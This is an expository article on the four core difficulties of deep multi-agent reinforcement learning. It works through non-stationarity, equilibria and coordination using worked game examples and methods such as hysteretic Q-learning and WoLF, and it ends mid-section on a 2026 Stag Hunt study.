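# The four core difficulties of deep multi-agent reinforcement learning

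## From one learning agent to several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents into one environment, where they learn at the same time. The agents may share a goal, like robots filling orders in a warehouse, oppose one another, like poker players, or do some of each, like cars merging onto a motorway. In deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, neural networks rather than tables hold what the agents have learned, an approach that became popular in the mid-2010s. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) counts among the field's successes AlphaStar, a system that in 2019 ranked above 99.8% of human players of the strategy game StarCraft II.

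Several agents learning in a shared environment face four difficulties that a single agent does not. First, each agent's environment seems to change, because the other agents are learning too. Second, the agents' rewards may conflict. Third, the number of possible action combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Fourth, some guarantees that hold for two agents fail for three or more. Each difficulty removes something a single agent can rely on, so it helps to look at the single-agent case first.

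### One agent

The standard model of a single agent's learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

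The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is its rule for the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of its rewards from some step onwards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinking the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Solving the process means finding a policy with the highest possible expected return from every state. Value functions measure progress towards such a policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

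*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the field's first full textbook, illustrates all this with a Mars rover returning to base. The rover can drive straight down a steep slope, with equal chances of reaching base (reward 10) and being destroyed (reward −10). Or it can take a longer route past Site A and Site B. Each of the first two legs has a reward of −1, and the rover may get stuck on the rocks, with a reward of −3 and no way to continue. The probability of getting stuck is 0.1 on the first leg and 0.2 on the second. The last leg, from Site B to base, is safe and has a reward of 10.

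With $\gamma = 0.95$, we can compute the values by working backwards. Site B is worth 10. Site A is worth $0.8(-1 + 0.95 \times 10) + 0.2(-3) = 6.2$. The long way from the start is worth $0.9(-1 + 0.95 \times 6.2) + 0.1(-3) \approx 4.1$, and the slope is worth 0, so the rover should take the long way. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the long way is worth −0.03, so the rover should take the slope. The discount factor is therefore part of the problem, since changing it can change which route is best.

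This calculation used the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not know. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, does without them. After each step the agent adjusts its estimate for the action it has just taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The term $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the target, a new estimate of the action's value, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Suppose the rover starts with every estimate at 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$. The first time it drives from Site B to base, its estimate for that action rises to 1. The next time it drives from Site A to Site B, the target includes $0.95 \times 1$, so the reward at base now affects the estimate for an earlier action. Q-learning converges to the optimal policy if the agent tries every action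 in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of $1/k$ on the $k$-th visit meets both conditions on the learning rates. The usual way to keep trying every action is to take a random action with some small probability and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters $\theta$, and the agent moves them in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$:

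$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \gamma^t \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

In words, actions that preceded high returns become more likely. REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) estimates this expectation by playing out whole episodes and averaging. Returns vary a great deal from one episode to the next, so the estimates are noisy. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) calls this large variance the main limitation of policy-gradient methods.

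Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by learning two things side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate of return, here $V$, and it judges each step as it happens:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \left[ r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \right] \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The bracketed term is positive when the step turned out better than the critic predicted, and the update then makes that action more likely. The step size is $\beta$. Many current multi-agent methods are actor-critic methods with a more elaborate critic.

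A table with one entry per state is impractical for a video game, where the agent may never see the same screen twice. A neural network can replace the table and generalise, so that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. But an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others, including those used to compute the target. Successive experiences also closely resemble each other. Albrecht and colleagues describe a spaceship that lands from the right for several episodes in a row. Its network specialises in approaches from the right, then does badly when the ship has to come in from the left.

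The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015, has a remedy for each problem. A replay buffer stores past experiences, and the learner trains on random samples from it, which breaks up runs of similar experiences and lets the learner use each experience several times. A target network, a copy of the main network that the learner updates only occasionally, keeps the targets fixed between updates. Albrecht and colleagues tested the two remedies separately and together on a small grid where one agent had to fetch one item. Plain Q-learning with a neural network learned slowly and erratically. Adding only the target network made no notable difference, and adding only the replay buffer helped a little in some runs. With both, the agent quickly reached near-optimal returns.

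A replay buffer makes sense only if old experience still describes the environment. The rover's does, because the slope is as dangerous now as it was a thousand episodes ago. The convergence guarantees likewise assume that the transition and reward probabilities stay fixed. Yang and Wang note that the existence of an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time also depends on this assumption. A single learner's targets move as its estimates and policy change, but its environment stays fixed. Once other agents are learning in the same environment, it no longer stays fixed, and the usual conditions on learning rates and exploration are generally not enough to ensure convergence.

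### Several agents in one environment

A stochastic game extends the Markov decision process to $n$ agents. At every step, each agent $i$ chooses an action from its own set $A_i$, and these simultaneous choices form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ and each agent's reward $R_i(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ depend on the whole joint action. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a repeated matrix game, in which a table gives the payoffs for each joint action.

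Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and Michael Littman brought them into reinforcement learning in 1994 as Markov games. Both names are still in use. In the Agents Lab blog post *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, Albrecht says both refer to the same model and warns against citing Littman for games with hidden information, since Littman assumed that every agent sees the full state.

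Agents often cannot see the full state. A card player cannot see the other hands, and a robot sees only what is in front of its camera. In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent receives its own observation, which may be incomplete or noisy, and its policy must choose actions based on the history of those observations. A single agent that knew the rules of its world could in principle calculate the exact probability of being in each state, though the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state. With several agents, it would also have to calculate probabilities for what the others had seen and done. In practice, deep methods use recurrent neural networks, which process the observations in sequence and learn what information to retain.

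Games also differ in how the agents' rewards relate. In a common-reward game all rewards are equal. In a zero-sum game they always add up to zero, so that with two players one's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game they may be related in any way. Three small matrix games, with payoffs from Albrecht and colleagues, show one of each:

| Game | Rewards | Structure | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
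| Coordination | 10 each if both pick the same one of two actions, otherwise 0 | Common-reward | Both pick A; both pick B; both toss a fair coin |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 to the winner, −1 to the loser, 0 for a draw | Zero-sum | Both pick each action a third of the time |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 each if both cooperate, −3 each if both defect; otherwise 0 to the defector and −5 to the cooperator | General-sum | Both defect |

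The last column needs explaining. For a single agent, "maximise your expected return" is a complete statement of the problem, because one can check whether a given policy could be improved. Papers on multi-agent learning often state the problem in the same words, but Agents Lab calls it ill-posed in that setting. An agent's return depends on what the others do, so one can't judge its policy without specifying theirs.

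Game theory's answer starts from the best response. Write $U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for agent $i$'s expected return when it uses policy $\pi_i$ and all the others use the policies $\pi_{-i}$. A best response is a policy that earns the agent the most against those fixed policies:

$$\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the others, so that no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite matrix game has at least one, and later work extended the result to stochastic games. Checking a candidate is simple in principle. For each agent, one fixes the other agents' policies and solves the single-agent problem that remains to see whether the agent could do better.

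An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get −3 when both could have had −1. In the coordination game, players who toss coins get 5 each on average, half of what they would get in either of the other two equilibria, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The kind of equilibrium also matters for the choice of algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors the only equilibrium is random, so an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, as a Q-learner does once it stops exploring, cannot play it. A policy-gradient learner can, because its policy may put any probability on any action.

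### Three ways to train

The most direct way to train a group is to treat it as one agent. A central controller receives all the observations and chooses the joint action, so any single-agent algorithm runs unchanged. Since no learner remains outside the controller, the environment is stationary again. In a common-reward game where the controller sees the full state, Q-learning over joint actions keeps its single-agent guarantee and finds the best joint policy.

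In other settings, the controller has three problems. First, it needs a single number to maximise, so when the agents' rewards differ, somebody has to decide how to combine them. Adding them up serves the group's total, but Albrecht and colleagues point out that there may be no way of combining them that leads to an equilibrium. Second, it has to choose among many joint actions, already 216 for three agents with six actions each. Third, it has to receive information from every agent and send instructions back. Agents that all see the full state can avoid this communication by each running a copy of the controller, working out the whole joint action and carrying out their own part. This doesn't work when each agent sees something different, because the copies no longer have the inputs they need.

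In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The agents don't need to enumerate joint actions, combine rewards or exchange messages. But each agent's environment is no longer fixed, because its transition probabilities depend on the other agents' policies and change whenever those agents learn.

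Independent learning often works despite this problem. Albrecht and colleagues compared independent and central Q-learning on an 11-by-11 grid where two agents had to collect two items, one of which needed both agents at once. Over 50 training runs, the independent learners improved faster because each had 6 actions to try in every state, while the central learner had 36. Both approaches ended at the best joint policy, which collects both items in 13 steps. This was an easy case for independent learning, since the grid was small and the two agents had a full view of it and little conflict of interest. But the textbook also cites a larger comparison, by Papoudakis and colleagues in 2021, in which independent learners often performed about as well as the best specialised methods on common-reward tasks.

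Much of the field has adopted a compromise called centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training uses information from all the agents but each trained agent acts on its own observations. Actor-critic methods suit this well because the critic is needed only during training. It can therefore use every agent's observations and actions, while each actor uses only its own observations. Someone must be able to gather all that information during training, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible when the agents are trading programs owned by competing companies. Yu, Olshevsky and Chin (2024) add in *Tree Search for Simultaneous Move Games via Equilibrium Approximation* that several of the best-known methods of this kind work only in cooperative settings.

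### Where the list of four comes from

Yang and Wang established the four difficulties as a set. Their survey has a chapter on the field's "grand challenges", with one section each on combinatorial complexity, multi-dimensional learning objectives, non-stationarity, and scalability when the number of agents is much greater than two. Four years later, Yu and colleagues restated the list in a few short paragraphs and lowered the threshold for the scalability problem to anything "beyond two players".

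They describe the last difficulty, scaling past two players, almost entirely as the other three getting worse. If each of $N$ players has the same $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^N$ joint actions, so every new player multiplies the count by $|A|$. More players can also disagree in more complicated ways, and more learners make the environment shift more. On this reading, scaling is hardly a separate difficulty, except that some guarantees are lost. In a two-player zero-sum game, for instance, all equilibria have the same value for a given player. With three or more players, this is no longer true in general, even if the rewards still add up to zero.

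Other authors list different difficulties. Wong and colleagues name computational complexity, non-stationarity, partial observability and credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared reward. They find complexity and non-stationarity in every type of problem they survey, and the other two only in some. Albrecht and colleagues list non-stationarity, scaling, credit assignment and equilibrium selection, the question of which of several equilibria the agents should settle on. The most recent list, given by Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, is non-stationarity, partial knowledge of the environment, credit assignment and scalability. They too say that increasing the number of agents makes the other difficulties worse.

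All of these lists include non-stationarity and growth with the number of agents, but they differ on what else to include. Equilibrium selection is close to what Yang and Wang classify under objectives, since it arises only because "maximise your return" no longer determines a single answer. It can arise without a conflict of interest. The two good equilibria of the coordination game suit both players equally well, but the players can still fail to coordinate by choosing actions from different equilibria. Partial observability is a serious obstacle, but a single robot with a bad camera faces it too. Credit assignment between agents is harder to leave out. It gets worse as the group grows, which is a reason to treat it together with the growth of joint actions, but it already arises when two agents share one reward.

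## How other learners make an agent's environment look non-stationary

An independent learner records only its own part of each joint action. The other agents' actions appear in its data as unexplained variation in the results of its own actions, and the pattern of that variation changes as those agents learn.

### The environment that one agent experiences

To work out what agent $i$ experiences, take the game's true transition and reward functions and average them over the other agents' actions. Write $a_{-i}$ for those actions and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ for their joint probability, which is the product of the individual probabilities $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$ if the agents choose independently. Then

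$$\bar T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

$$\bar R_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

where $R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$ is the expected reward for the joint action. Together, $\bar T_i$ and $\bar R_i$ define a Markov decision process with agent $i$ as its only agent, known as the induced environment. While the others keep their policies fixed, it is an exact substitute for the game. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves that whatever policy agent $i$ follows, its states and actions have the same probabilities in both, and its expected return is the same. So Q-learning keeps its single-agent guarantee against frozen partners, and what it finds is a best response to them.

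But both formulas include the other agents' policies, so $\bar T_i$ and $\bar R_i$ generally change when another agent updates its policy, even though $T$ and $R_i$ stay the same.

Malenfant also bounds the size of the change. Let $D$ be the largest amount by which an update to the others' joint policy changes the probability of any set of their joint actions in any state. The update then changes agent $i$'s expected reward for an action by at most $2 R_{\max} D$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. If the others choose independently, $D$ is no larger than the sum of their individual shifts, so every extra learner can add to the change. Slower learners cause less change. In a two-player corridor game that Malenfant solved exactly, a pattern of behaviour stayed common among an agent's successful runs for a time inversely proportional to its partner's learning rate.

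### A partner who changes

Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Each gets a reward of 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If agent 2 chooses A with probability $p$, agent 1's expected reward is $10p$ for A and $6(1-p)$ for B. These are equal at $p = 0.375$.

| What agent 1 learns from | Value of A | Value of B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner plays A 80% of the time | 8 | 1.2 | A |
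| Partner plays A 37.5% of the time | 3.75 | 3.75 | Either |
| Partner plays A 20% of the time | 2 | 4.8 | B |
| Equal shares of data from the 80% and 20% periods | 5 | 3 | A |

When the partner moves from 80% to 20%, agent 1's best action flips, even though the payoffs stay the same. If agent 1 always plays A, its expected reward falls from 8 to 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as one in which an agent's expected return can change while both the game and its own policy stay the same.

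The simplest way to make the problem stationary again is to freeze the partner's policy, at 80%, 20% or any other value. Another is to give agent 1 the partner's action as an input, so that it learns one value for each joint action. These values are 10, 6, 0 and 0, however often the partner chooses each action. In *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) explain the appeal of centralised critics in this way, since a critic that sees every agent's observations and actions doesn't encounter unexpected changes in the dynamics. In a game with many states, conditioning on everyone's actions keeps the transition and reward functions fixed but not the returns, which still depend on how the other agents will act later. Agent 1 also still has to guess its partner's next action before choosing its own.

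The third way is to enlarge the state to include the other learners' internal state, such as their network weights and replay buffers. The game and the learners then change together at each step, under fixed rules. Malenfant requires an enlarged state of this kind whenever partners have lasting memory or learn in the middle of an episode. But agent 1 can't see its partner's weights. In principle, it could keep a probability distribution over the joint state and the other agents' policies. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) describes this as the way to recover a Markovian signal, but notes that the distribution is hard to maintain when there are several agents.

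Without the enlarged state, the Markov property can fail. The partner's current policy depends on earlier rounds, including agent 1's choices in them, so the current state of the game does not contain everything needed to predict what happens next. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (2011) gives formal conditions under which this happens.

### Where the convergence proof breaks

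The standard proof that Q-learning converges treats each update as a noisy step towards $HQ$, where $H$ is an operation that turns one table of values into another:

$$(HQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The proof relies on two facts. First, $H$ is a contraction, meaning that if two tables differ by at most $d$ in any entry, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after $H$ is applied to both. Applying $H$ repeatedly therefore leads to a single table $Q^*$, the optimal values, which $H$ leaves unchanged. Second, the target from a single step of experience equals $HQ$ on average, so the errors cancel out as the learning rate shrinks.

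For agent $i$, $H$ contains $\bar T_i$ and $\bar R_i$, so it changes as the other agents learn, and we write it as $H_t$. Each $H_t$ is still a contraction with its own optimal table $Q^*_t$, but the updates no longer all move, on average, toward the same table. Relative to any fixed $H$, the targets contain an error of $H_tQ - HQ$, which need not average to zero.

The usual conditions on the learning rate don't fix this, and they can make it worse, because the shrinking rate that lets a single learner converge also slows its response to a change in its partner. Suppose agent 1 uses a rate of $1/k$ on the $k$-th try of an action, so that its estimate is the plain average of every reward the action has brought. If it has tried each action 1,000 times when the partner switches from 80% to 20%, it needs about 2,430 more tries of each before its average for B overtakes its average for A. With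 a constant rate of 0.1 it needs about 12, but its estimates never settle, because each new reward of 0, 6 or 10 moves them again.

Claus and Boutilier (1998) pointed out in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* that convergence is still possible if the other agents eventually settle. But the other agents are also learning, and whether they settle depends partly on whether agent $i$ does. A convergence proof therefore has to account for all the learners at once and use some property of the particular game. Albrecht and colleagues note that all known convergence results cover restricted kinds of game, and some cover only games with two agents and two actions.

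Independent learners don't always converge, even in two-action games. Albrecht and colleagues describe a 2010 analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of independent Q-learning with infinitesimally small steps. It predicts convergence to a Nash equilibrium in some classes of these games, no convergence in others, and convergence only under certain conditions in the rest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which belongs to the last group, the learners can behave chaotically without ever converging, and their average rewards are then higher than at the equilibrium. Policy-gradient methods also lose their convergence guarantees. Yang and Wang cite a proof that these methods fail to converge in some linear-quadratic games, a simple class in which the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic.

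### Bootstrapping and old experience

Two standard parts of deep reinforcement learning add to the problem. The first is bootstrapping, the use of one estimate to compute the target for another. Suppose that before playing the coordination game, agent 1 can either enter it or take a sure reward of 6. With $\gamma = 0.95$, entering is worth $0.95 \times 8 = 7.6$ while the partner plays A 80% of the time, but only $0.95 \times 4.8 = 4.56$ once that drops to 20%, so the right decision changes from entering to taking the sure reward. The partner doesn't act at this first step, and the step itself looks the same as before. Agent 1 has to relearn the values inside the game before the correction can reach the earlier step. In a long task, the correction has to travel back through many steps, and the partner's policy may have changed again before it arrives.

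The second is the replay buffer. Old experience remains valid for a single learner, but when a partner is also learning, each stored reward reflects the policy the partner had at the time, which an ordinary buffer doesn't record. In a buffer with equal shares from the two periods, the average reward is 5 for A and 3 for B, as in the last row of the table, so A looks better even though it now earns 2 and B earns 4.8. The ranking stays wrong until the old data make up less than about 29% of the buffer, which takes roughly 700,000 steps after the switch if the buffer holds the last million steps.

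Those figures assume that agent 1 tried both actions equally often. Suppose instead that it took the better action 90% of the time, so mostly A in the first period and mostly B in the second. Most of its data on A then come from the period when A was good, and the values estimated from the buffer are 7.4 for A and 4.4 for B. If the agent had already switched to B, training on this buffer would push it back to A, even though B is now better.

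Some evidence suggests that stale data matter in practice. Papoudakis and colleagues report that independent Q-learning did significantly better on a StarCraft task when Foerster and colleagues (2017) reweighted old experience to match current conditions. This was only one task, but the gain is what one would expect if outdated samples were part of the problem.

### Other reasons why the same action pays differently

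Suppose agent 1 plays A for many rounds and gets 10 in some and 0 in others. One possible explanation is that its partner is learning, but there are others.

| Cause | Example in the coordination game | Do the probabilities change over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomness | The partner tosses the same weighted coin every round | No |
| Partial observability | The partner plays A whenever a light is on, and agent 1 can't see the light | No, the rule is fixed but agent 1 lacks an input |
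| Outside drift | The payoff when both play A slowly falls from 10 to 2 | Yes, whatever the agents do |
| A learning partner | The partner moves from 80% A to 20% A | Yes, partly in response to agent 1 |

Agent 1 should average over as much data as possible when it faces ordinary randomness, but not when it faces either kind of drift, as the plain average above showed. If the light stays on for several rounds at a time, agent 1 can gain by remembering recent rounds and guessing whether it is on. Maisonhaute and colleagues likewise distinguish change caused by other learners from change in the environment itself, which a single agent can also face.

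A learning partner responds to what agent 1 does, unlike a payoff that drifts by itself. If agent 1 keeps playing B, a partner that learns from its rewards will tend to move towards B. Agent 1 therefore partly causes the changes it has to adapt to, and some of the methods in the next section use this.

An independent learner often can't tell these cases apart from its own rewards alone. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) adds exploration as another possible cause. A partner that has settled on A but occasionally takes random actions hasn't changed its policy, yet an agent that adapts to those actions may set off further changes. This noise grows with the number of agents. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability that at least one explores is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon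 = 0.1$, that is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten.

### Are common-reward games exempt?

Yang and Wang make an exception for games in which all agents have identical interests. They argue that each agent can ignore the others' policies because it knows they will act in their shared interest. The environment then stays stationary, and single-agent algorithms still apply.

The two-action game above already contradicts this. Its agents always receive the same reward, and the best action still flips. Nothing in the formulas for $\bar T_i$ and $\bar R_i$ depends on whose rewards are equal. One might reply that the example is unfair, since it simply assumes that the partner drifts away from the better action. In a game that Claus and Boutilier devised, called the climbing game, the agents' own learning produces the change. Each agent has three actions, and both receive the number in the table:

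| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

At the start, both agents choose more or less at random. Against a random partner, agent 1's actions are worth −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67 on average, so it comes to prefer C. Agent 2's averages are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, so it also prefers C. They settle on C and C, which yields 5. With agent 1 reliably playing C, agent 2 learns that B now yields 6. Once agent 2 plays B, agent 1 learns that B yields 7. They stay there and never reach the reward of 11, because either agent would get less by switching alone.

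In their experiments, Claus and Boutilier saw learners follow this path, along which agent 1's best action changed from C to B only because agent 2 had learned something. This change is an example of non-stationarity in a common-reward game, and Claus and Boutilier described the learner's environment as non-stationary from the outset.

Yang and Wang's claim is partly right. Each switch in the climbing game raised the reward that both agents share, from 5 to 6 to 7. A sequence of such improvements can't return to where it started, whereas agents with opposed rewards can cycle through the same actions. Claus and Boutilier argue that independent Q-learners converge to an equilibrium in repeated common-reward games, provided that their learning rates meet the usual conditions, every action keeps a nonzero probability and is tried infinitely often, and exploration fades away in the long run. So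 a single-agent algorithm can work in such a game because the partner's behavior eventually settles, even though the partner wasn't stationary all along.

The guarantee also doesn't specify which equilibrium the agents reach or how long they take. Claus and Boutilier warn that it may have limited practical value in complicated games, because each successive switch takes longer as exploration fades. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, independent Q-learners with carefully tuned exploration ended at the best outcome of the climbing game in only 16% of 500 trials.

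### What the moving target doesn't explain

Non-stationarity does not explain why the agents miss the reward of 11, as freezing the partner shows. If agent 2 played at random forever, agent 1 would face a stationary problem whose correct solution is C, and if agent 2 played B forever, the correct solution would be B. At every stage of the path, the agent that moved made the right choice given what its partner was doing, so an agent that could track its partner instantly and without error would still have ended at 7. The partner's changes even helped, since without them the two would have stayed at 5.

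Miscoordination keeps them from reaching 11. If agent 2 splits its remaining choices evenly between B and C, A is agent 1's best action only when agent 2 plays A at least 65% of the time. At the start of learning, agent 2 plays it about a third of the time. Matignon and colleagues call an outcome like (A, A) a shadowed equilibrium. If one agent deviates from (A, A), the payoff can be −30, while a deviation from (C, C) never gives less than 0, so C looks better as long as the agents are exploring.

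The two problems can occur separately. In the two-action game, agent 1 still preferred A after its partner had moved to B because its estimates were outdated, and fresh data would have corrected them. In the climbing game, fresh data lead the agents to a payoff of 7, and to reach 11 from there, both must change their actions at about the same time.

Claus and Boutilier's results with joint-action learners support the same conclusion. These agents observe each other's actions and learn a value for each joint action, so the values they are learning stay fixed. In a simple coordination game, they did only slightly better than independent learners. A second game had two outcomes worth 10, a safe outcome worth 2, and a penalty if the two agents aimed for different 10-point outcomes. The larger the penalty, the less often the agents settled on an outcome worth 10. Agents that settled on the safe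 outcome had by then learned the whole payoff table, including the better outcomes, but neither agent could reach one alone.

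## Methods for learning while the other agents change

To cope with partners that keep learning, an agent can make its own updates smaller or skip some of them, correct old experience for what its partners have learned since, use their actions as inputs during training, or predict what they will do next. Practical systems often combine these methods. None of them stops the partners from changing, and most don't address the miscoordination in the climbing game.

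### Smaller and more selective updates

In a common-reward game, a low reward may only mean that a partner was exploring. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, therefore gives low rewards less weight. It computes the usual error, $\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$, but applies a smaller learning rate when the error is negative:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0 \\ \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases} \qquad 0 < \beta < \alpha$$

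Against a random partner in the climbing game, action A brings 11, −30 and 0 equally often. With small steps, the estimate settles where the upward and downward moves balance. If $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, this happens when $11 - Q = 0.1\,[(Q + 30) + Q]$, so $Q \approx 6.67$. The same calculation for the other actions changes both players' rankings:

| Estimates against a random partner | A | B | C |
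|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, ordinary Q-learning | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| Agent 1, hysteretic | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5.42 |
| Agent 2, ordinary Q-learning | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Agent 2, hysteretic | 6.67 | 4.76 | 4.17 |

Both players now prefer A, which leads to the reward of 11. This happens only if $\beta$ is less than a seventh of $\alpha$.

The drawback is that the learner also gives little weight to bad luck that has nothing to do with its partner. Suppose an action pays 10 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. Its hysteretic estimate settles at about 9.1 instead of 5, so the agent prefers the action to a sure 6. An older method by Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) sets $\beta$ to zero, which is safe only if the game itself has no randomness. Optimism also makes little sense against an opponent, who may have caused the bad outcome on purpose.

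Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. The agent ignores a negative error with probability

$$\ell(s,a) = 1 - e^{-\kappa\, \tau(s,a)}$$

and otherwise updates as usual. The "temperature" $\tau(s,a)$ shrinks each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the constant $\kappa$ sets how lenient it is at a given temperature. On average, this has the same effect as a hysteretic rate of $\beta = (1-\ell)\alpha$, so in the climbing game A looks best to both players while $\ell$ is above about 86%. As leniency fades, the estimates return to ordinary averages. If each player's partner is by then playing A most of the time, they stay with it. If leniency fades too early, they go back to C.

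Agents can also learn at different speeds. If agent 2's learning rate is much smaller than agent 1's, agent 1 can get close to a best response before agent 2's policy has moved far. Bowling and Veloso's "win or learn fast" rule (2002) varies the speed over time:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta_i \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i, \qquad \eta_i = \begin{cases} \eta_{\text{slow}} & \text{if agent } i \text{ is winning} \\ \eta_{\text{fast}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

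Under Bowling and Veloso's WoLF rule ("Win or Learn Fast"), an agent learns slowly when it is winning and quickly when it is losing. It is winning if its current policy gets more reward against the opponent's current policy than its equilibrium policy would. Bowling and Veloso proved that, with infinitesimal steps, this rule converges in two-player, two-action games, including games where learners with a constant rate cycle without converging.

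Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, limits how far a policy moves on one batch of data. For each action in the batch, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)$, and then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \min\left( \rho\, \hat A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A \right) \right]$$

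where $\hat A$, the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than the critic's estimate. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good action that the old policy took half the time gets no further push once its probability reaches 60%. Schulman and colleagues designed this for single agents, but it also limits how much each agent disturbs the others. The limit applies to each agent separately, though. If ten agents each make their own action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes about 6.2 times as likely.

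### Keeping cooperation when the partner is noisy

Optimistic learners can find a good joint action and then lose it. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study this in the Stag Hunt, where two players each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. Stag pays $r_c$ if both choose it and $r_s$ to a player who hunts it alone, while hare always pays $r_h$, which lies between the two. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner does so with a probability of at least

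$$p^* = \frac{r_h - r_s}{r_c - r_s}$$

With payoffs of 10, 6 and 0, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than 60% of the time. Suppose a partner who hunts stag explores for a while and falls below that threshold. The agent then learns to hunt hare, which gives its partner a reason to do the same, and ordinary learning doesn't return them to hunting stag. Ganguly and colleagues argue that hysteretic and other optimistic methods are good at finding cooperation but lose it when noise in the partner's actions persists.

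In the stag example, caution makes cooperation easier to lose. A standard way to make an agent cautious is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from each action's expected return. Only stag has an uncertain return, so the penalty applies only to cooperation. With a multiple of 0.2, the threshold rises from 60% to about 69%.

Their alternative applies the caution to the agent's learning steps. The agent keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often its partner hunts stag and multiplies each gradient step by

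$$\frac{1}{1 + \beta\, \hat p\,(1 - \hat p)}$$

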